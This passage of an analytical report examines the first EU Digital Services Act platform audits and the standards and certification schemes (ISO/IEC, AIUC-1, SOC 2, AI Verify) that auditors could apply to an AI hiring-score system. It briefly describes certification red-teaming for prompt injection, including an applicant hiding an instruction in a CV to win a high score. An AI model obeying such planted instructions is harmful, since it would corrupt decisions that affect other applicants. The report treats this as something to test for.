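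The auditors found faults, especially where they could compare a record with a number or a date. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to the company's internal data and got different figures from those in Zalando's public transparency report. EY found that YouTube had missed its own four-day deadline for 14% of the explanations of moderation decisions that it had to send to a public database. Deloitte could not reach a conclusion on some of LinkedIn's figures because LinkedIn had no documented list of the steps and systems that produced them. The auditors used ordinary ISAE 3000 procedures, which worked on platforms much as they do on accounts.

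Wikipedia's perfect result is only partly reassuring. Zornetta points out that Holistic AI found Wikipedia compliant with a duty to use standard reporting templates before the rules establishing those templates came into force.

### Duties left without a conclusion

Holznagel read most of the first-round reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, which uses EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube as its main examples. At Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 obligations because the Commission was investigating whether the platform had breached them. They included the duties to protect minors, to avoid manipulative design, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) note that this last term covers subjects from illegal content to elections and gender-based violence. KPMG withheld six conclusions on TikTok for the same reason. With AliExpress and Instagram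 included, Zornetta's table has 53 such missing conclusions.

EY argues that it lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for an opinion because the investigations might bring out significant contrary evidence. It also states that Facebook cooperated fully and put no limits on EY's work.

In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) traces this approach to the European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group had advised its members that they should often not reach a conclusion on an obligation under investigation, since the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

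The argument about unseen evidence has some force, because an auditor who knows that a regulator may hold contrary evidence should be less confident in a positive conclusion. But the auditor could still reach a negative conclusion if the available evidence was bad enough, or report the test results before declining to conclude. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip an obligation because of an investigation, and thinks an investigation is a reason to test more. Because auditors declined to conclude in these cases, readers learned least about the duties that the regulator was most concerned about.

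### Criteria from the law or from management

EY's criteria for auditing Facebook mostly repeat the text of the law. Where Meta, Facebook's owner, had defined a vague term, EY added that definition under the label "Management's definition". For example, Meta defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting manifestly illegal content as seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no case in which EY interpreted the law itself or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

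EY's contract with Meta states that EY will not give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report makes Meta responsible for "making interpretations, defining ambiguous terms".

This is hard to reconcile with the auditor's duty under ISAE 3000 to judge whether criteria are suitable. "Within 72 hours" is a more reliable criterion than "timely", but an auditor cannot tell whether 72 hours is a relevant and neutral benchmark without some view of what the law demands. A company that sells a "fair" scoring system could benefit in the same way, by writing its own definition of fairness and hiring an auditor who had agreed not to question it.

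An auditor who does the checks properly can still miss a fault if the criteria are weak. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after users had chosen it. EY did not mention the problem. If the criterion is only that the option exists, a platform can meet it without keeping the user's choice.

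Holznagel sees some value in the reports because they reveal benchmarks that platforms had kept private. Regulators and campaigners can now argue about whether 72 hours, for example, is fast enough.

### No assurance on the algorithms

EY's report on YouTube also states, under the heading "Inherent limitations", that EY gives no opinion or conclusion, "nor any form of assurance", on how YouTube designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. EY's other reports contain much the same disclaimer, as do KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. EY's reasons are that it examined the algorithms only as far as it needed to for evidence of compliance, and that algorithms may not always work as intended or precisely enough, may carry over their programmers' biases and may repeat errors.

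The disclaimer makes sense for some obligations. An auditor can check whether YouTube accurately describes the main parameters of its recommender system (the software that chooses which videos to suggest) without vouching for the suggestions. EY inspected the system's code and documentation and reported that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description.

The disclaimer makes much less sense for systemic risks. Platforms must assess how their recommender systems contribute to those risks, and auditors must analyse whether the countermeasures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". It is hard to see how an auditor could give reasonable assurance on the countermeasures while giving none on the design or operation of the recommender system. Holznagel calls the disclaimer a white flag and observes that suspecting algorithms may be biased or imprecise is a reason to investigate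 them.

The auditors mostly checked whether platforms had followed a process. EY inspected YouTube's criteria, thresholds and reasons for scoring each risk, but it is unclear from the report whether EY questioned them. Albert, who reviewed all 19 reports, found the same approach in most of them. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but they did not suggest that any particular feature should have had one.

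When auditors did test something, the reports often describe the test only briefly. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content, EY inspected a submission and saw that the sender got a confirmation. Holznagel contrasts this with an evaluation under an earlier German law on social media, in which evaluators sent platforms many notices and watched what happened.

### FTI Consulting's audit of X

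FTI Consulting did not follow the larger firms' advice and reached conclusions on X's handling of systemic risk, even though the Commission had been investigating it since December 2023. Some of these conclusions were negative, and no other first-round auditor reached negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce these risks.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not provide it. X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy leaves more borderline content online but limits how widely it spreads. FTI criticised X for counting the policy only as a safeguard and not considering whether it could also create risks.

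FTI was also more willing to set its own criteria. The Act requires terms and conditions to be in clear language, so FTI applied readability tests to X's terms and disclosed the benchmark. These tests are a limited measure of clarity, but another auditor could repeat them.

However, FTI's audit is an imperfect model. Its criteria are often implicit, and most of its criticisms concern missing procedures. Zornetta notes that the report does not clearly explain which assurance framework FTI used. FTI also cleared X on points where other evidence suggests problems. For example, X reported 19,828 automated moderation actions, but none of its entries in the public database recorded the use of automation. X may also have been less compliant than other platforms to begin with, in which case any competent auditor would have written a critical report.

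X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the continuing investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation. Albert raises the possibility of audit capture, in which the auditor becomes too deferential to the company it audits. The order of events is consistent with that suspicion but does not prove X's motive, and other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically.

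### How firms tested the same duty

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first-round audit reports on four platforms. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. For each platform, the paper examines three duties that concern algorithms and records how the auditor verified compliance, what evidence it cited, which limits it admitted and what it concluded.

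| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Could not confirm that changing the settings had the right effect throughout the audit period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", without giving a figure | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors | Withheld a conclusion on the related general duty to protect minors |
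| Do not target advertising with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that contracts made another party responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

None of the tests in the last row would show whether an advertising system uses harmless-looking data about people's interests to reach those with a particular illness. In the first row, EY tested the effect of a setting at YouTube but only its availability at Facebook and Instagram, so the same firm used different methods under the same standard.

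The study also found that TikTok got worse conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while other platforms passed on the basis of thinly supported claims. If this pattern is general, it penalises platforms whose auditors are candid, but four reports by two firms are too few to show that it is general. The study relied on the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more work than they described.

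DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, a comparison of eight platforms, found similar differences on another duty. Platforms must let users declare that a post contains commercial content, which matters mainly for influencers. The auditors interpreted this duty differently, and some tested it more rigorously than others, but they found every platform compliant.

### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also test platforms with simulated users, a method the group uses in its own studies. The auditor creates accounts that differ in one respect, has software or people operate them in the same way, and records what the platform shows each account. This gives evidence of what the system does without relying on the platform's explanations, which can be misleading, as researchers have found on TikTok. The auditor can also repeat a test for weeks and use the same measure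 on every platform.

Their worked example concerns the ban on profiling minors for advertising. The auditor sets up one group of accounts with ages from 14 to 17 and another from 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, sexes and countries. Each account searches for and watches videos on its assigned topic, such as gaming or fitness, then uses the platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor counts the advertisements that match the assigned topic. If the minors do not see significantly fewer of these than the adults do, the authors conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

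The test does not support that conclusion. A platform that profiled nobody would fail because it would show both groups similar advertisements. A platform that profiled minors half as often as adults could pass, although the law forbids the practice whenever the platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. With few accounts, a real difference could also fail to reach statistical significance. A better test would compare minors with different interests. If accounts that watch gaming videos later see more gaming advertisements than accounts that watch fitness videos, the platform is probably using their history. The auditor would still have to rule out that the advertisements merely match the video on the screen. This test also would not show whether the platform can detect children who lie about their age.

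The paper acknowledges several other weaknesses. Auditors need separate software for each platform and question, simulated people behave less naturally than real ones, and researchers have had trouble replicating earlier results. The method also cannot examine security, staffing or governance, so the paper recommends using it alongside conventional audits.

Auditors could use this method without a new law or assurance standard. The regulation already recommends simulations and adversarial tests, and ISAE 3000 generally treats evidence that the auditor obtains directly as more reliable. But the method still depends on criteria, because somebody has to decide how large a difference between accounts counts as a breach.

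### The later rounds

The second round of reports came out in late 2025. KPMG's Dutch firm, whose international network carries out some of the audits, analysed reports on 23 services, four of them new. Positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The share of overall opinions that were negative hardly changed, from 84% to 83%, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

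Conclusions on recommender systems improved. In the first round, 13% to 25% of them were negative, depending on the duty, and in the second none were. According to KPMG, platforms now describe the main parameters of these systems better, though many still say too little about how they weight those parameters. Negative conclusions became more common for some duties that auditors can check against records. The share rose from 15% to 43% for the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they had reported.

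The overall shares of positive and negative conclusions leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. For the central duty to assess systemic risks, 32% of services received a positive conclusion, 45% a positive one with comments and 5% a negative one. The auditors could not conclude on the remaining 18%. Because of the number of investigations, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, yet X received a negative one. KPMG also found that auditors still tested the same duties differently and disclosed their methods with varying clarity. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, even though it kept the same auditor.

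A higher pass rate does not necessarily mean that platforms handle risks better. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared the platforms' first and second risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how the platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate.

Platforms were publishing the third round at the end of 2026. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, this round also covers a code of conduct on disinformation. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe the reports as long and often hard to understand. They have built a searchable library for comparing them across companies and years.

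The audits will soon also cover an AI chatbot. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and its additional duties begin at the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Under the audit rules, its first audit report will be due about a year later.

### Why the auditors avoided the algorithms

ISAE 3000 explains only part of what happened. Solarova and colleagues argue that its techniques suit static systems and cannot show how an algorithm behaves over time. Yet KPMG, using ISAE 3000, recognised that it needed evidence for TikTok's whole audit period and reported that it did not have enough. Deloitte also used the standard and found 17 breaches at Booking.com. Of the two auditors that did not use it, one produced one of the most critical first-round reports and the other produced the most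 lenient. The standard allowed thorough work, but it also allowed EY to accept Meta's definitions and exclude the algorithms.

The lack of agreed criteria explains more. The auditors' findings were most precise where the law or the platform provided a number, and vaguest on systemic risk. Zornetta recounts that when the Commission consulted on the draft regulation in 2023, large audit firms warned that leaving auditors to define the criteria would make results harder to compare and might weaken auditors' independence. Mazars, another audit firm, asked for harmonised procedures and benchmarks. Still, FTI's readability tests show that an auditor can propose a criterion without waiting for an official one.

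The regulation also made it easy for auditors to be cautious, because it directed them to the platforms' own benchmarks and required tests of algorithms only in certain circumstances. Yet it demanded reasonable assurance on very broad duties. An auditor who must be highly confident that a platform has "effective" safeguards has a strong reason to check only whether the platform documented them. One respondent to the consultation suggested limited assurance instead, which might have matched the evidence better but would have required even less work from auditors.

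None of this explains why EY assessed systemic risk at YouTube but not at Facebook. The same vague law applied to both, and the main difference was the Commission's investigation. The likelier cause here seems to be that the firms wanted to avoid contradicting the Commission and the liability that might follow. Platforms also choose and pay their auditors, and X's replacement of FTI may discourage other firms from being as critical.

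Inexperience probably mattered in the first year. CCIA Europe (2023), a technology trade association, had asked for first-year audits to cover a single point in time, because platforms and auditors were developing controls and audit standards at the same time. In the second round, platforms improved their documentation and disclosures, which fits this explanation. Inexperience explains the auditors' behavior less well, since they continued to withhold conclusions during investigations and to test the same duties in different ways.

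Most of the shallow testing probably occurred because the duties were vague and the regulation directed auditors to the platforms for definitions. Fear of a dispute with the regulator probably explains most of the missing conclusions. It is hard to be more precise because few platforms have changed auditors. X did, but the two auditors examined different years, and X's own conduct may also have changed.

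## Which agreed criteria exist for judging an AI system?

The platform auditors were most precise where the law or the platform had supplied a number. Standards bodies have published many documents on AI systems in general since 2021, but these contain very few numbers. Most of the published criteria would let an auditor conclude that a company follows an orderly process or measured something by a recognised method, but hardly any would let the auditor conclude that the result is good enough.

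*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's digital technology agency, ITU, groups AI standards by purpose. They cover how organisations manage AI, how individual systems are assessed, how certifiers work, and engineering details such as data formats. An auditor also needs to know what would make a company fail an audit.

### Certificates for how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first international standard for AI management systems. It covers policies, roles and responsibilities, risk management, and evaluation and monitoring, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025). ITU adds that the standard requires organisations to keep improving these arrangements at each stage of development.

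As Brown warned, a company with good governance can still sell a biased system. Suppose the company with the scoring system has a policy that requires a named director to sign a review of selection rates every quarter. The company has decided to act only if an impact ratio falls below 0.60. The director signs every review, and the ratio for women is 0.65 each time. A good certifier would ask why the company chose 0.60. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum ratio, and the company is following its policy.

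The certificate may also cover less than a buyer assumes. The standard's definition of an organisation, repeated in a later document on bias (ISO/IEC, 2024), allows a company to include only part of itself in the management system. A certificate for the head office's AI governance team would give an employer little assurance if a different unit built the scoring system.

The certificate is still useful to an auditor because a company that keeps records of its tests and approvals is easier to examine, and the auditor might decide to test and rely on some of its controls. But the auditor would need separate evidence about what happened to applicants.

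ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that certify AI management systems. According to ICAEW, the requirements cover certifiers' skills, independence, confidentiality and procedures, and accreditation bodies can use the standard to assess certifiers. Auditing an AI management system takes technical, legal, ethical and auditing knowledge that one person seldom has. Common requirements should make certificates from different firms more comparable.

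ISO/IEC 42006 covers only audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but Mallowah of ICAEW, who also sits on the British committee for AI standards, points out that people sometimes assume from its title that it covers AI audits in general. A firm that meets ISO/IEC 42006 has shown that it can certify management systems, but not that it can test a hiring model.

ISO/IEC 42005 focuses more on the individual system than the management standard does. ITU describes it as an eight-step method for assessing a system's impact. The company could use it to work out who might suffer if the scores were wrong, and an auditor could check whether the company followed the steps. Like the management standard, it helps a company find a problem but doesn't define how large a problem is acceptable.

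### Technical documents that describe methods

International Standards carry the most authority of the technical documents that ISO and IEC publish. Technical specifications cover subjects that are still developing, and technical reports mainly provide information. Several of the documents most relevant to the scoring system are technical specifications or technical reports.

The basic document on bias is technical report TR 24027, in which ISO/IEC (2021) describes ways to measure and assess bias throughout a system's life and calls bias an active area of research. The report has remained current for five years, so an auditor can cite it as a recognised source of measures. However, it does not specify which measure to prefer for warehouse jobs or what value would be too low.

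TS 12791, the 2024 specification that supplied the definition of an organisation, builds on that report and covers how to reduce unwanted bias. It deals with choosing data sources, adjusting and labelling data, testing the data before use, testing the running system, and checking again when outside conditions change. It also covers systems for which several organisations share responsibility, as the scoring company and the employers do. Its contents place acceptance criteria in the first stage of a project, alongside identifying the people affected and their needs.

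ISO/IEC calls these treatment techniques "agnostic of context", so the document is useful to many industries but is the wrong place to look for a limit suited to one kind of job in one country. It covers classification (putting cases into categories) and regression (predicting a number). The scoring system does both, since it calculates a score and then sorts applicants at the cut-off. If the company added a chatbot to interview applicants, the auditor would need other guidance for the chatbot.

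The published document on accuracy is TS 4213 (ISO/IEC, 2022), which specifies methods for measuring how well a model classifies. It would cover the decision to pass or reject an applicant, but not the accuracy of the score itself. Its replacement, a full International Standard, will also cover regression, clustering and recommendation. ISO/IEC had sent the draft to its members for comment by June 2026, and the German standards body listed it as a draft in a July edition.

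An auditor could give a clean opinion that the company had measured its error rates in accordance with TS 4213 even if the system was wrong about 40% of applicants. An employer could trust that figure and compare it with another vendor's. But the opinion would be dangerous in an advertisement that mentioned the standard and left out the result.

The transparency document, ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), is a full International Standard. It sets out a taxonomy, or organised list, of the kinds of information people might need about an AI system, and explains what each item means and why it matters to different groups. The company could use the list to decide what to tell employers about its training data. An auditor could check that the company had used the terms correctly and that the information was true. The company must still work out what its readers need, and even complete information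 may not help a rejected applicant understand the decision.

The newest group concerns testing. TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, November 2025) adapts an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers use the system's risks to choose what to test and how. If there is a risk that the scoring system penalises career breaks, for example, they might test it on pairs of applications that differ only in a gap between jobs. The specification helps an auditor judge whether a company planned its tests sensibly, but it sets no limit on how many applicants with career breaks the system may wrongly reject.

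SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by a firm that sells certification, describes the series as just beginning. Progress on the other parts has been uneven:

- Part 3 gives guidance on verification and validation, including mathematical proof methods and simulation. The draft went back to the committee in October 2025, and ISO/IEC (2026) had a second draft in circulation by August.
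- Part 7 concerns red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025 and still had it at an early stage in March 2026.
- Part 8 would cover the quality of systems that produce text in answer to prompts. In May 2026 ISO/IEC listed it only as a new proposal.

The gaps are therefore largest for generative AI, the kind of AI that companies now use most visibly. ITU reports that a formal standard often takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. At that pace, a standard proposed in May 2026 would appear between late 2027 and mid-2029.

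### European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard may presume that it meets the matching legal requirement, but only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

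Two of the international documents already have European editions. CEN and CENELEC adopted the specification on treating bias in December 2024 as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024* (2024), and its Estonian catalogue entry does not link it to any directive or regulation. They adopted the transparency taxonomy in November 2025 as *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025). Both editions use the international text, so they are no more demanding than the originals.

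International standards do not always match the requirements of the EU AI Act. According to ITU, the European committee is comparing ISO/IEC texts with the clauses of EU law and developing new measures of its own. One document written specifically for the Act, the draft quality management standard prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. It again deals with how a provider organises its work.

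The standards are late, and this has affected the law's timetable. The Act's main requirements for systems such as hiring tools were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until standards and other support were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest. The need for a postponement shows how much lawmakers had relied on technical experts to say what broad legal duties mean.

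### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

Private schemes have moved faster. AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Schellman, an audit firm that works with the scheme, argues that older governance frameworks predate the wide use of agents. An agent's wrong decision can set off further actions in connected systems before anyone notices. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality standards, warns that the scheme is the commercial initiative of one small company.

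In October 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, gave AIUC-1 much more weight by announcing a joint offering with AIUC that combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The SOC 2 half is ordinary assurance work. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) explains that licensed, independent accountants use the framework to assess controls over an organisation's information systems. They judge those controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For the scoring company, a SOC 2 report might show who can alter a score and whether the company protects its logs. That would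 be valuable to an auditor who needs complete logs to calculate impact ratios.

The AIUC-1 half examines a particular product. Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud computing security, describes the main steps. AIUC's team identifies gaps and helps the company fix them, which may mean new policies or software changes. AIUC then attacks the system with realistic hostile inputs, looking for invented facts, data leaks, unsafe use of other software, harmful outputs, and prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that trick an AI system into misbehaving. Finally, an auditor weighs the evidence and decides whether the system conforms to the standard. Schellman offers these audits, and so does the British Standards Institution (BSI), according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

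*AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, a company that sells AI customer-service agents, estimates that certification takes roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, but it stays valid only if the technical testing is repeated at least every three months. This partly addresses the problem of systems that change after an audit, though a new version could still be in use for most of a quarter before anyone tests it.

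A certificate for one product does not cover the vendor's other products. KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to obtain AIUC-1 certification, but the certificate covered only one platform, aIQ Capture. The certification involved more than 900 technical tests of that platform. To interpret those tests, a buyer would also have to know how often the platform failed and how many failures the standard allows.

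AIUC writes the standard, helps companies meet it and runs the tests. In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads a firm that benefits from the scheme, welcomes the pairing with SOC 2 as a step towards more rigorous assessment. But Desai also argues that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is reviewing. The separate audit reduces this concern, though the auditor may depend heavily on AIUC's test results.

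For the scoring system, the pairing would cover security well but fairness poorly. The risks that the Cloud Security Alliance names would matter if an applicant hid an instruction in a CV to get a high score, but they have little to do with whether women reach the cut-off less often than men. Some of the benchmarks may also change soon, because the AICPA has proposed revised Trust Services Criteria. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

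### AI Verify and BSI's testing service

Singapore's AI Verify is a framework and software toolkit that companies use to test their own AI systems. Its 2023 version combines technical tests with process checks, in which the company records whether it has documents showing that it followed good practice. The results go into a standard report. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023) is a sample report on a fictional lender's model for predicting which borrowers will default.

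The sample covers 11 principles through 85 process checks, but only explainability, robustness and fairness have a technical test. The lender answered "yes" to 32 of the checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The summary lists all three technical tests as "successfully run", which means that the software finished them, whatever the results.

The model was right on 50% of the original cases, no better than the average for a coin toss. Its accuracy fell to 26% when the toolkit altered the data slightly. The report describes this drop as large and suggests improvements, but does not give the model a failing result.

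The explainability test ranks the inputs by their influence on the predictions, and the top eight include age, gender and race. The advice next to the chart covers how much of this the lender should disclose, but not whether a lender should use race at all. The fairness test compares error rates only by gender, because the user selected that characteristic. The largest gap it reports is 0.04. If the company considers a gap negligible and acceptable, the toolkit recommends no further action.

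AI Verify gives an auditor repeatable tests with visible results, which most management standards lack. The auditor could rerun the tests on the same data and compare the numbers. But the company chooses which characteristic to test, how to measure it and what gap is acceptable, so the report is closer to a well-organised self-assessment than to an independent judgement.

BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service provides independent testing. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the service as verifying that an AI system performs as intended by examining its algorithms, models and datasets. BSI uses technical standards to keep the work consistent, including ISO/IEC 24027 for measuring bias. An independent test gives an employer better evidence than one the company ran alone. However, "as intended" raises the same problem as the company's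 own limit of 0.60, because the company could intend a lenient standard of fairness, and a system that met it could still fall short of what an employer expects.

The following table compares the main criteria and what each could contribute to an opinion on the scoring system.

| Criterion | Object | Threshold | Maturity | Use for the scoring system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management of AI | Process requirements; no limit on bias or error | International Standard, 2023 | Shows who has to check selection rates and act on them |
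| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Requirements for skills, independence and procedure | International Standard, 2025 | Makes certificates from different firms more comparable |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in systems and decisions | None | Technical report, 2021 | Supplies recognised measures |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treatment of bias | No limit for a particular use | Technical specification, 2024 | Shows where the company should have looked for bias |
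| ISO/IEC 12792 | Information about a system | None | International Standard, 2025; also a European one | Helps find gaps in what employers know |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Performance in classification | None | Technical specification, 2022; replacement in draft | Makes error rates comparable |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Testing of AI | Rules for testing; no required result | Technical specification, 2025 | Helps judge the company's test plan |
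| SOC 2 | Controls over information systems | Trust Services Criteria | Long-standing; revision proposed | Supports reliance on the logs |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent or product | Conformity with the private standard | Recent commercial scheme | Tests resistance to manipulated CVs |
| AI Verify | A model and the company's records | The company decides | Toolkit; 2023 version | Gives the auditor tests to repeat |
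| BSI's testing service | Algorithms, models and datasets | Performance "as intended" | Commercial service | Provides independent test results |

### The study of AI governance tools

An agreed method can also be bad. The UK roadmap warns that some assurance tools do not reduce risk, and cites a finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The figure comes from *Risky Analysis*, a December 2023 report by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon for the World Privacy Forum, an American research group. *Risky Analysis* reviewed 18 tools, mostly from governments and international organisations, so 38% is seven tools.

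Kaye and Dixon counted tools that mentioned, recommended or contained methods they considered faulty, and did not measure harm. Their sample is also a weak guide to the commercial market, since many of the tools were guidance documents and frameworks that no assurance firm sells. The qualifiers "may" and "could" in the roadmap are therefore important, and the percentage is not a failure rate for AI audits.

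The criticized practices include using SHAP, a technique for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction, as a general solution to explainability. AI Verify's sample report ranks inputs by their SHAP values. Another criticized practice is applying the American four-fifths rule, the origin of the 0.80 limit for impact ratios, outside the setting for which US regulators devised it.

That objection is weaker for the scoring system than for many others. US regulators wrote the rule as a rough guide for spotting possible discrimination in hiring, so an American employer who uses it that way stays close to its purpose. A lender in another country who treats 0.80 as proof of fairness is using the number without regard to that purpose. An auditor would have to find out where a familiar threshold came from before relying on it, even if a government's own guidance recommended it.

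### Would fixed thresholds claim a false consensus?

The UK Government decided that certifying assurance processes was premature because best practice and the standards that describe it are still emerging, so certification "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". Its roadmap adds that certification is static and would make it harder for firms to improve their methods. The roadmap covers the certification of auditors' processes, not of AI products, but its argument applies more strongly to pass marks for AI systems, on which experts agree even less than on methods.

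A false consensus does more harm under ISAE 3000, because auditors may presume that a recognised body's criteria are suitable. Suppose an ISO committee had made a ratio of 0.80 between two groups' pass rates the standard test of fairness. Auditors could apply it with little inquiry unless something suggested a problem, and companies would adjust their systems until they reached 0.80. If 30% of men passed, a ratio of exactly 0.80 would mean that 24% of women did. Among 4,000 women, 240 fewer would reach an interview than if the rates were equal, and statistics alone cannot settle whether that is acceptable.

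A committee's agreement may also represent few people. ITU reports that civil-society groups, smaller companies and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part in standards work, while staff of the largest technology firms have disproportionate influence. Rejected applicants, for example, would have had little say in the choice of 0.80. ITU also finds that it is hard to turn contested values such as fairness into rules that suit different legal systems through standards procedures.

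Waiting also has drawbacks, because if nobody else sets a threshold, the company will set one, as Meta did for "timely" decisions. In principle the auditor should challenge a weak choice, but the platform audits suggest that many would not. Employers would then receive clean opinions on several scoring systems, each measured against a different limit. The UK roadmap says that, without mature standards, it is unclear what requirements AI systems and their auditors should have to meet.

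Standards bodies could avoid part of the difficulty by separating how to measure a system from what results are acceptable. ISO and IEC have made real progress on measurement, and a binding rule on how to calculate and report an error rate would not require agreement on the highest tolerable rate. Limits on error or inequality determine how harm is divided between employers and applicants, so legislators and regulators have a better claim to set them. Setting such limits seems most feasible for a narrow use with an experienced regulator. In medicine, for example, an ITU standard specifies test protocols and thresholds of evidence for AI-driven software.

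Until such limits exist for hiring, a standard could require companies to publish the measured impact ratios, the threshold they chose and their reasons for choosing it. An employer who considered 0.80 too lenient could then apply 0.90 to the same figures. The auditor's opinion would still be useful because it would cover the figures as well as the company's chosen threshold.

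## How much testing is enough for an opinion?

Even with an agreed threshold, an auditor has to decide how much evidence would show that a system meets it. Some claims need no sampling. For example, a computer can recalculate the impact ratio from every application in the logs. The auditor has to sample when a person must examine each case, or when the claim concerns applications the system has not yet processed.

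Suppose the system also uses a language model to write a short reason for each rejection, and the company claims that fewer than 1% of these reasons are false. A false reason might state that an applicant has no forklift licence when the CV lists one. Somebody has to compare each reason with the application, and the model may write a different reason if it is run on the same application again.

### How auditors plan ordinary tests

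Auditors plan their work around three risks. Inherent risk is the chance that a claim is wrong before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or correct the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it. Auditors often write the relationship as a product:

> audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

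The auditor can directly change only detection risk, by testing more or better. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of approving a false claim and puts inherent risk at 80%. If good controls reduce control risk to 25%, detection risk can be as high as 25%. Without controls to rely on, control risk is 100%, and detection risk can be no higher than 6.25%.

These percentages are judgements. ISAE 3000, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, lists the same three risks but describes assessing them as a matter of professional judgement "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". "Reasonable assurance" therefore does not mean 95% confidence. The European Commission's rules for platform audits apply the model to algorithms and require an analysis of all three risks for every obligation.

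The multiplication can also mislead, because it works only if detection risk means the chance of missing an error that the controls have already missed. If the auditor reuses the company's test data, the auditor's tests and the company's controls may miss the same errors. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes an AI evaluation method not yet validated in practice, gives the range for two checks that fail 10% and 20% of the time. Both fail together 2% of the time if they are independent, but could do so up to 10% of the time if they are not.

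When sampling, the auditor also sets a tolerable rate of deviation, the highest failure rate the auditor could accept. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British standard on audit sampling, allows auditors to choose the sample size by formula or by judgement. Patron Accounting, an accounting firm, reproduces tables that it attributes to the AICPA's sampling guide. At 95% confidence, with no deviations expected, the tables give a sample size of 59 if the tolerable rate is 5% and 29 if it is 10%. Samples this small are often enough in a financial audit because the auditor usually has other evidence, including evidence about controls.

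### Controls over a model that nobody wrote line by line

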